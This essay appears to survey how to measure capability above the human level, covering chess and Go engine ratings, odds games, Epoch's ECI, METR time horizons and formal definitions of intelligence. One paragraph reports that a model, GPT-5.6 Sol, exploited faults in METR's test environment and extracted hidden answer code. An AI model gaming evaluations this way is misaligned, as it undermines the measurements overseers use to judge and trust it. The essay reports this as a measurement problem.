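His other methods extrapolate from the accuracy of human moves, and their results conflict. When he plots players' average error per move against their ratings, a straight line through recent tournament data reaches zero error at a rating of about 3200, well below those of existing engines. When he plots how often players choose the engine's favourite move, the line reaches 100 per cent at a rating above 5000. Since strong engines agree with each other only about 75 per cent of the time, he considers 75 per cent a better target, which the line reaches at a rating inside his range. He warns that his data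 are too noisy to support many conclusions about ratings above 3100.

Laskos estimated a rating limit of roughly 4400 to 4800 from the effect of thinking time. Each doubling of an engine's time raises its rating by less than the previous doubling, and the estimate assumes that the gains keep shrinking. Another participant objected that the curve describes existing engines, and that a program able to search the whole game might not follow it. Draws may also cause the shrinkage. According to a post in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, the gains stop shrinking as thinking time increases if the tester counts only wins and losses.

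Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, proposes a ceiling of about 4000 Elo, arguing that a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. That is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but the figure of 4000 doesn't follow from it. One of his readers extrapolated the rising share of draws in engine games around 2010 and got a ceiling of 3800, which the reader would now lower towards 3700.

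Perfect play may not have a single rating. If chess is a draw, a machine that had the true value of every position could choose at random among the moves that keep the draw. It would never lose, but it would set no traps, so it would win only when opponents blundered on their own. Such a machine could have a lower rating than Stockfish. Regan avoids this problem by asking for the highest rating any player could reach.

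### How long machines took to cross the human range

Mac Hack, a program from MIT, entered human chess tournaments in 1967 and played about as well as an ordinary club player. Belle reached master level in 1983. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, still drew matches with the best commercial programs in 2002 and 2003, but Kramnik lost one in 2006. Machines took about 30 years to improve from club player to world champion, and the step from master to champion took nearly half of that time.

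In Go, the weaker player can even out the game by placing extra stones on the board before it starts, and one stone corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. In 1998 a strong amateur gave Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs, 29 stones and still won. Ten years later MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional who had given it nine stones. In 2012 Zen beat another professional who had given it four. DeepMind's AlphaGo won without any handicap, 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. After decades at the level of weak amateurs, Go programs went from beating professionals with nine extra stones to beating them with none in under eight years.

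Chess engines kept improving after they had surpassed all human players. In a CCRL rating list from March 2013, reproduced in a forum post titled *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*, the top engine was Houdini 3, at 3320. That is 472 points below the leader in May 2026. The two lists seem to use nearly the same scale, since Rybka 4.1 has a rating of 3202 on the first and 3212 on the second. The average gain is about 36 points a year, though part of it comes from running the newer engine on eight processors instead of four.

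Whether the rise has flattened depends on the measure. Stockfish gained about 130 points in 2020, when it began to use a neural network to judge positions (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). Progress since then looks steady by the developers' figures. They claim gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, which appeared in September 2026. But SCCT (2026), a private tester who started the games from strong openings, rated Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, with 73 per cent draws. The three-point difference is within the margin of error, so by this test progress has almost stopped.

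Thinking time is a third measure, and draws distort it less. According to its developers, Stockfish 17 analyses at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14, released about three years earlier, at roughly the same quality. If that pace held, the time needed for a given quality of analysis would halve about every 15 months, which is exponential improvement. The same few years of engine development therefore look linear, flat or exponential depending on the measure.

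Go scoring normally rules out draws, so strong programs can still beat each other from the usual starting position. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero more than 1,400 Elo points higher, a gap about three times what chess engines gained on CCRL's lists in 13 years.

### Games at a handicap

A chess engine can give odds by starting without one of its pieces. This gives the human a real chance of winning, so the results help measure the gap in a way that ordinary games no longer can. The best-known engines that play this way are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself.

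| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
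| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | lost by 14 points to 20 |
| Queen | Grandmaster Nikita Petrov | 1 minute | 12 wins, 12 draws, 9 losses |

The knight match comes from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and both rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The queen games come from a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025).

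Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the queen-for-knight games, in which Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. The open challenge offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table. Only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day.

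All of these opponents began with positions that a perfect player would win. They lost because Leela avoids simplifying and keeps creating problems for them. Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied the odds games, thinks that playing the best moves matters much less at a handicap than creating tension, even if that means sacrificing more pawns. Another commentator, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says that the program picks the "trickiest" move over the strongest, and suspects that this would work less well against other engines. In the Jerusalem games, no human won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by an engine, and some lost with over 90.

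A handicap measures the gap by how large an advantage in resources the weaker side needs to make up for playing worse, whereas a rating measures it by how often the stronger side wins from an equal start. Handicap games also show how the gap changes with conditions such as the time limit. Leela calculates quickly, so extra minutes mostly help the human. Playing without a rook, it performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the long games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs, estimates in Leela Chess Zero's report that in long games against Leela, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. On those estimates, Carlsen would be the favourite in a long game if Leela started without a knight.

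Time can serve as a handicap too. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play as well as the world champion with a thousandth of his time, though nobody seems to have tested this in a match.

Go players measure differences in skill in handicap stones. Before AlphaGo, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, two stones in 2018 and beat him. When the Korean program HanDol gave Lee Sedol two stones in 2019, he won one game and lost another. Two stones is a small handicap between amateurs, but here it is the gap between a program and the best professionals, who would rarely beat the program in an even game.

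### From closed games to open-ended tasks

Chess engines passed people and then slowed down near a limit somewhere above 3500, and that limit comes largely from the rules of chess. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey cites the slowdown and thinks it likely that AI in general will also hit a limit at some multiple of the human level. But curing diseases or running a company has no starting position from which both sides can force a draw, as some games do. At noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can draw against any opponent, so the result doesn't measure how the child's intelligence compares with a superintelligence's. Chess between engines is getting closer to that condition, and testers have to pick lopsided openings to see any difference between them.

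The gap in chess isn't enough to conclude that machines will beat us by similar margins at everything. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear result at the end of each. An AI that designs drugs has to wait for experiments, and one that runs a company can't rerun a year to try different decisions. Games are also contests, in which a slightly better move can decide the whole result. Most work has no opponent who exploits every mistake, so being slightly better often produces only a slightly better outcome.

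Even within a single game, a program with a superhuman rating can lose to a human. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against an engine that professionals could not beat. Researchers had trained another program to search for weaknesses in top Go engines, and it revealed that they fail to detect when an opponent slowly encircles one of their groups. Pelrine learned the technique and used it without a computer's help during the games. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths can fit the resulting cycle, in which professionals would beat Pelrine, the engine would beat the professionals, and Pelrine beat the engine.

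## Test-score indices and task length as measures of AI capability

Writing software or answering science questions involves no opponent, so researchers rate AI models by the tasks they can do. Two of the best-known ratings are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon. Both use a logistic curve to predict a model's performance from its ability and the task's difficulty. Although their formulas are nearly identical, the best ECI score has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since late 2024, while time horizons, measured in minutes, have grown closer to exponentially.

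### How the ECI turns many test scores into one number

A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, can only compare models whose strength roughly suits its difficulty. The ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41 and traces the method to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind.

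The formula is

expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

This has the form of the Rasch model with a slope added. *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* determines how quickly the score changes as *C* moves away from *D*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

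Epoch has to infer all three quantities from the scores. Suppose, for example, that every benchmark has a slope of 0.2. Model X scores 50 per cent on benchmark 1, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y scores 88 per cent on benchmark 1, which places it 10 points above X. Y scores only 27 per cent on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 lies 5 points above Y. Model Z scores 73 per cent on benchmark 2, which places it 5 points above that benchmark. Z is therefore 20 points above X, although the two models were not tested on the same benchmark.

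The real slopes differ between benchmarks, and Epoch estimates each one from how widely the benchmark separates models that other benchmarks have also compared. Because every estimate depends on the others, Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The fit gives a range of plausible capability values for each model, and Epoch publishes their average and an interval that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability.

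As with Elo ratings, the zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary. The benchmark scores don't determine the unit either, since doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every slope changes no prediction. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of ECI scores have no meaning.

### Why the assumed curve sets the size of the steps

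Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That claim depends on σ, the link function, which relates ability to scores. Epoch uses the logistic curve, the standard choice, but other curves also rise from 0 to 1. For example, the complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−e<sup>*x*</sup>), approaches 1 much faster than it leaves 0.

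The yearly test scores in the first section rose from 5 to 95 per cent. Inverting each link function converts these scores into abilities, from which we can calculate the yearly gain.

| Change in score | Gain with the logistic link | Gain with the complementary log-log link |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 per cent | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 12 to 27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 27 to 50 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 50 to 73 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
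| 73 to 88 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 88 to 95 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Progress was steady with the first link but slowed by almost two thirds with the second. A single benchmark can't show which link is right, because both reproduce its scores exactly.

Several overlapping benchmarks provide some evidence about the distances between models, provided that all the benchmarks follow the same curve apart from being shifted and stretched. Epoch's model assumes this, but there's no strong reason why a set of coding problems and a set of visual puzzles should share a curve. If each benchmark may have its own rising curve, the scores establish only the order of the models, because one could stretch the capability scale between 140 and 150, redraw every benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores.

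A different link would probably change the small steps in the ECI more than its overall shape, since dozens of benchmarks overlap along the scale. A gradual change in the benchmarks is a more serious concern. If new benchmarks cover ever narrower ranges of ability, a small improvement raises scores a lot. The fit can correct for this by assigning these benchmarks steeper slopes, but estimating those slopes depends on the assumption that all the curves have the same shape.

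Because its slopes vary by benchmark, the ECI also lacks an advantage of the Rasch model, in which one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. A ten-point increase in ECI multiplies the odds by about two on WeirdML and about eight on ARC-AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Ge and colleagues, the tasks in the original study ranged from 66 that were each a small step in everyday software work to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours.

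METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its times are probably too long for a practised expert. The people it hires know little about the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

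Leaving out failed attempts could make METR's estimates of task length too short. If only one of five people solves a very hard problem, METR uses that person's time and ignores the time the other four spent before giving up.

Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits

*P*(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes

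*P*/(1 − *P*) = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>

If *β* is 1 and the horizon is an hour, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on a four-hour task.

This is an item response model in which log *h* is the ability and log *t* is the difficulty. Without the logarithms, going from a 1-minute task to an 11-minute task would be as big a step in difficulty as going from a 1,000-minute task to a 1,010-minute task.

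METR's model differs from Epoch's in two ways. It measures difficulty by how long tasks take people instead of inferring it from the AI models' scores, so the horizon has a unit that people can understand. It also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas Epoch's gives each test its own. The order of two AI models can therefore depend on the success rate chosen. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.5 has at least an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of up to 7.5 minutes, while one with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 has the same chance on tasks of up to 15 minutes. METR says that the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar, so such reversals don't seem to affect the overall trend.

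The Rasch model can be written equivalently with differences or with ratios. Epoch's ECI is the kind of number used in the difference version, and METR's horizon *h* is the kind used in the ratio version. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. If Epoch had published 2<sup>ECI/5</sup> and METR had published log *h*, the index would have looked exponential and the horizon roughly linear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons to put progress on an approximately linear scale.

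### Two steps of progress on both scales

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Their task-length horizons are about 4, 214 and 719 minutes, respectively. The ECI figures below come from a table that Epoch AI published with an analysis of GPT-4's long lead.

| Scale | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | Second step divided by first |
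|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 24.2 | 5.6 | 0.23 |
| Horizon in minutes | 210 | 505 | 2.4 |
| Horizon in doublings | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.30 |

The second step was about a quarter as large as the first by the ECI, but 2.4 times as large in minutes of human work. The third row takes the logarithm of the measurements in the second row, and it nearly agrees with the ECI. Most of the conflict therefore comes from the choice between *h* and log *h*, and very little from the difference between Epoch's benchmarks and METR's tasks.

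The figures have weaknesses. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes in January 2026, when it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March, before it produced the current figure for Opus 4.6, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. If the correction reduced GPT-5's horizon by a fifth, the second step would be 3.3 times the first, and the contrast between the scales would grow. In a later copy of Epoch AI's index, the ECI steps are 23.8 and 5.0 points, because each new batch of scores shifts the whole fit.

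The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon matters more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the second step would be 86 minutes, smaller than the first on every scale. At 66 hours, it would be about 18 times the first when measured in minutes.

### Whether an exponential horizon means linear ability

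Human completion times may themselves grow exponentially with difficulty. If so, exponential growth of the horizon is what steady growth of ability would look like. Let *d* be the difficulty of a task and *g* the ability of the people METR hires, and suppose that

*t* = e<sup>*d* − *g*</sup>

Each extra unit of difficulty then multiplies the time by e, and each extra unit of human ability divides it by e. Since log *t* is *d* − *g*, METR's formula becomes

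*P*(success) = σ(*β*((log *h* + *g*) − *d*))

On the difficulty scale, the AI's ability is log *h* + *g*. Each doubling of the horizon *h* adds about 0.69, so ability rises linearly over time if the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The assumption about human times is plausible. Psychometricians often model completion times this way, with a more able person finishing every task faster by about the same factor. Someone who has never programmed might need six months of study, or about a thousand working hours, to fix a bug that a programmer fixes in one hour, yet few people would say that the programmer has a thousand times the ability.

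It also means that a task's length depends on how fast the people hired to do it work. If METR had hired people who work twice as fast, every *t* and every *h* would be half as large, but the number of doublings between two AI models would stay the same.

But as with the Rasch model, one could just as well measure difficulty by e<sup>*d*</sup>, which is proportional to human time, and the AI's ability would again grow exponentially. Preferring the straight line requires a further judgement, such as the one about the programmer, or a reluctance to count a minor update as more progress than everything before it. Measured in minutes, Opus 4.6 made about as much progress as everything before it. According to Lee, its 12 hours were twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier.

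The best argument for measuring AI capability in minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour. If an AI can take over a 12-hour job instead of a 6-hour one, the employer saves twice as much in wages, regardless of how psychologists would measure the difference in ability. On this view, the time horizon measures usefulness, which may matter more than intelligence.

The reply is right about a single job but doesn't easily extend to the total value of the work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An AI with a one-hour horizon could therefore save a company thousands of hours if the work splits into small pieces. A longer horizon lets the company hand over work that doesn't split, but nobody knows how the value of that work is distributed across task lengths. METR also warns that its tasks are neater than most paid work, because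 they are self-contained and a program can check the result. Exponential growth in *h* therefore means exponentially longer tasks, but the savings could grow faster or more slowly than *h*.

### Horizons as failure rates per subtask

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, looks for a cause behind the measure. Sourbut treats the length of a task as a rough count of the different subtasks it contains. If an AI fails each subtask with the same probability *p*, its chance of completing a task with *n* subtasks is

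*S* = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The horizon is the *n* at which *S* falls to one half. For small *p* that is about 0.69/*p*, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon.

| Failure rate per subtask | Success rate per subtask | Horizon in subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 34 |
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 |

As the success rate on single subtasks rises towards 100 per cent in ever smaller steps, the horizon for whole tasks doubles each time. The odds of success on a subtask roughly double from row to row, from 49 to 1 up to 399 to 1, so their logarithm rises in nearly equal steps. A falling failure rate therefore produces both the exponential horizon and the linear ability scale.

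The formula adapts an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that constant failure rates fit METR's data reasonably well. It differs most from METR's logistic curve on long tasks. For an AI with a one-hour horizon, Sourbut calculates a chance of about one in sixteen million of completing a 24-hour task, while METR's formula with *β* = 1 gives 4 per cent. Tests on enough long tasks could therefore show which formula is more accurate.

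Sourbut interprets *p* more as the share of subtasks the AI cannot do than as the chance of a random slip. Some of METR's results support this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time.

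Sourbut points out that a long task may repeat similar steps or allow several routes to the goal, which makes it easier than the formula implies, while planning may get harder with length. Giving an AI more time to think also improves its results, which the simple model doesn't explain. Sourbut's best guess is that failure rates fall because developers train on exponentially more data, and that practice in software will therefore help little in fields such as medical discovery. This is a reason not to treat METR's horizon as a measure of general ability.

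### What the measures can show above the human level

METR can estimate an AI's horizon well only if the AI solves some long tasks and fails others. By May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but in its February progress report it called even the larger set nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

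Cheating makes the measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in that set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

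METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. A larger update followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence, and its title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite contains far longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

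Longer tasks can extend the horizon considerably, but they don't make it a measure of superintelligence. If no human can finish a task, there is no human completion time to measure. METR could ask experts to guess how long a large team would need, but the horizon would then be only as accurate as their guesses. Even with perfect times for everything people can do, the horizon couldn't distinguish an AI that could finish any job a human team could, however long, from a far more intelligent one. Neither would ever fall to a 50 per cent success rate, so both would have an infinite horizon. The horizon also doesn't measure speed or how far a result exceeds what the task requires.

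Epoch notes that the ECI has no maximum, but scores on its benchmarks cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjustment to a common range. A superintelligence that scored 99 per cent on all 41 benchmarks would therefore get no ECI. Mistakes in the answer key also limit what the index can measure. If 2 per cent of the official answers on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope were wrong, a perfect model would score 98 per cent. The formula would place it about 19 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and no improvement could move it higher.

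Harder benchmarks would raise that limit as long as someone can check the answers. Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. A computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could find, and anyone with a clock can tell whether a program runs faster. Such problems could distinguish between systems that are all well above the human level. But people judge philosophical arguments and choices of research direction, and they might give lower marks to a system with much better judgement than theirs where it disagreed with them.

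Measuring the gap between humans and a superintelligence on the ECI scale would also require placing humans on it. Most people do well on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. A single number can't represent both patterns, so the position of "human level" depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

METR has also proposed a measure based on money, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which people and AI systems spend the same amount, including computing costs, to achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. AI systems are often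 cheaper for small gains but fall behind as the budget grows. For six models, the expenditure horizon was between $0 and $3,300.

This measure grades results by degree, so it isn't capped at a human-set pass mark. But an AI that beat people at every budget would have no point of equal cost, so its expenditure horizon would also be infinite. METR could still report how many times more improvement the AI produces per dollar than people do. That would be a true ratio between a machine and people, but it would apply to only one training contest and would change with the price of computing.

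## Definitions of intelligence that make no reference to humans

METR has to time people doing its tasks, and Epoch relies on benchmarks that people write and mark, so neither scale extends far above the best humans. Other researchers have defined intelligence mathematically, in ways that would apply equally to a person, a chess engine or a superintelligence. These definitions imply different maximum scores, and the gap between a human and a superintelligence would mean something different under each.

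### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make "achieve goals" precise, Legg and Hutter use a repeating cycle in which the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In their simplest example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. It seems to Legg and Hutter that any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

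Legg and Hutter measure success by an agent's expected total reward. But the ranking of two agents can depend on when you stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another earns 0.2 per cycle during 80 cycles of exploration and then 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a stopping time, they include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

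The "wide range" consists of every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

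where *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that *π* can expect in environment *μ*.

The table below uses invented numbers and pretends that only three environments exist.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Perfect agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits long | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 bits long | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 bits long | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 0.001 | 0.275 | 0.376 |

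The specialist performs the most complex task perfectly but still scores almost zero. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score similarly, and they rank it below a very basic program that only remembers which actions have led to reward.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

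### The maximum score and the agent that reaches it

By construction, the score Υ can't exceed 1. No environment gives more than 1 in total reward, and the weights add up to at most 1 because Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. Legg and Hutter capped total rewards to avoid choosing a stopping date, so the limit on Υ isn't evidence that intelligence has a ceiling.

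AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that real programs can nevertheless come as close as one likes to AIXI's score on a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. For example, a program could store AIXI's actions for the first million cycles in a table and act arbitrarily after that. It would lose almost nothing if later rewards count for little. Nobody knows how to work out the table's entries, but the proof shows that for every program there is a slightly better one. A scale such as 1/(AIXI's score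 − Υ) would therefore rank all programs in the same order as Υ and have no upper limit.

A gap in universal intelligence has a fairly clear meaning. Υ is roughly the reward an agent can expect in an environment whose program was written by tossing a coin for each bit. If a human scored 0.5, no superintelligence could score twice as high, even if it could solve countless problems that no human could. Tasks with long descriptions also count for very little. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight below 10<sup>−300</sup>, and even the combined weight of all environments above a given length approaches zero as that length increases. A superintelligence that outperformed people only at very complex tasks might therefore score barely higher than they do. It could gain more from tasks that are simple to state but hard to solve, such as factoring large numbers.

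Nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that a human might score low compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

### How the programming language changes the ranking

*K* depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. An extra 300 bits hardly matter when describing a very long string, but they can change an environment's weight in Υ by a factor of 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>.

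Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of machine can affect the scores. They construct a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment, in which one first action leads to "heaven" (the highest reward forever) and another to "hell" (no reward ever). Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Anyone who knows AIXI's first action on an ordinary machine can build a machine on which that action leads to hell. AIXI then scores almost nothing, while any agent that takes a different first action scores close to the maximum. On another machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

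Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude such machines. Hutter considered requiring that short programs can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and a rigged machine can meet the requirement. Leike and Hutter describe a rigged machine that makes AIXI obey any fixed rule for as long as the rule's expected average reward stays above 0.001. This machine needs only about ten extra bits to run a program written for the standard machine.

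*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that very powerful agents will do well on any machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. That weakens the objection for a superintelligence, which could learn which first move leads to hell. The paper concedes that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents. Humans are limited agents, so the measured gap between humans and a superintelligence would still depend on the machine.

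### Tests built from random programs

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate random programs in BF, an eight-symbol programming language to which they added a ninth symbol, and use each program as an environment. A program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so simple environments appear more often and don't need to be weighted separately. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over the sample. They run each program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that agents that act at random score zero. They discard programs that need more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle.

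The programming language determines what the AIQ rewards. Short programs in Lisp, which was designed for processing lists, would mostly produce environments made of lists, while Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Simple languages such as BF favour small abstract problems like the sequence puzzles in IQ tests. Legg and Veness would prefer a machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but that is much harder to build. They tested only artificial agents.

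In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal intelligence test meant to suit people, animals, robots and extraterrestrials. Hernández-Orallo later developed this into a research programme called universal psychometrics, which measures a task's difficulty by the computation needed to find a solution, and a system's ability by how difficult its tasks can become before it fails. This scale needs no human reference group and has no fixed maximum. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave people and a simple learning program the same test of randomly generated environments, and they scored about the same. Since the people could do far more than the program outside the test, the result suggests that small random environments miss most of what makes people more capable.

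### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures a mind by how unlikely its results would be without it. One ranks all possible outcomes by the mind's own preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimization power = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

If only one of a lock's 1,024 settings opens it, a person who finds that setting has achieved the best of 1,024 outcomes, which scores −log<sub>2</sub>(1/1,024), or 10 bits. If all 1,024 outcomes are instead ranked from best to worst, the second best scores 9 bits because two outcomes are at least as good. The 32nd best scores 5 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are as good or better. If one mind's result scores 20 bits more than another's, random choice would match or beat the weaker result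 about a million times as often as the stronger one.

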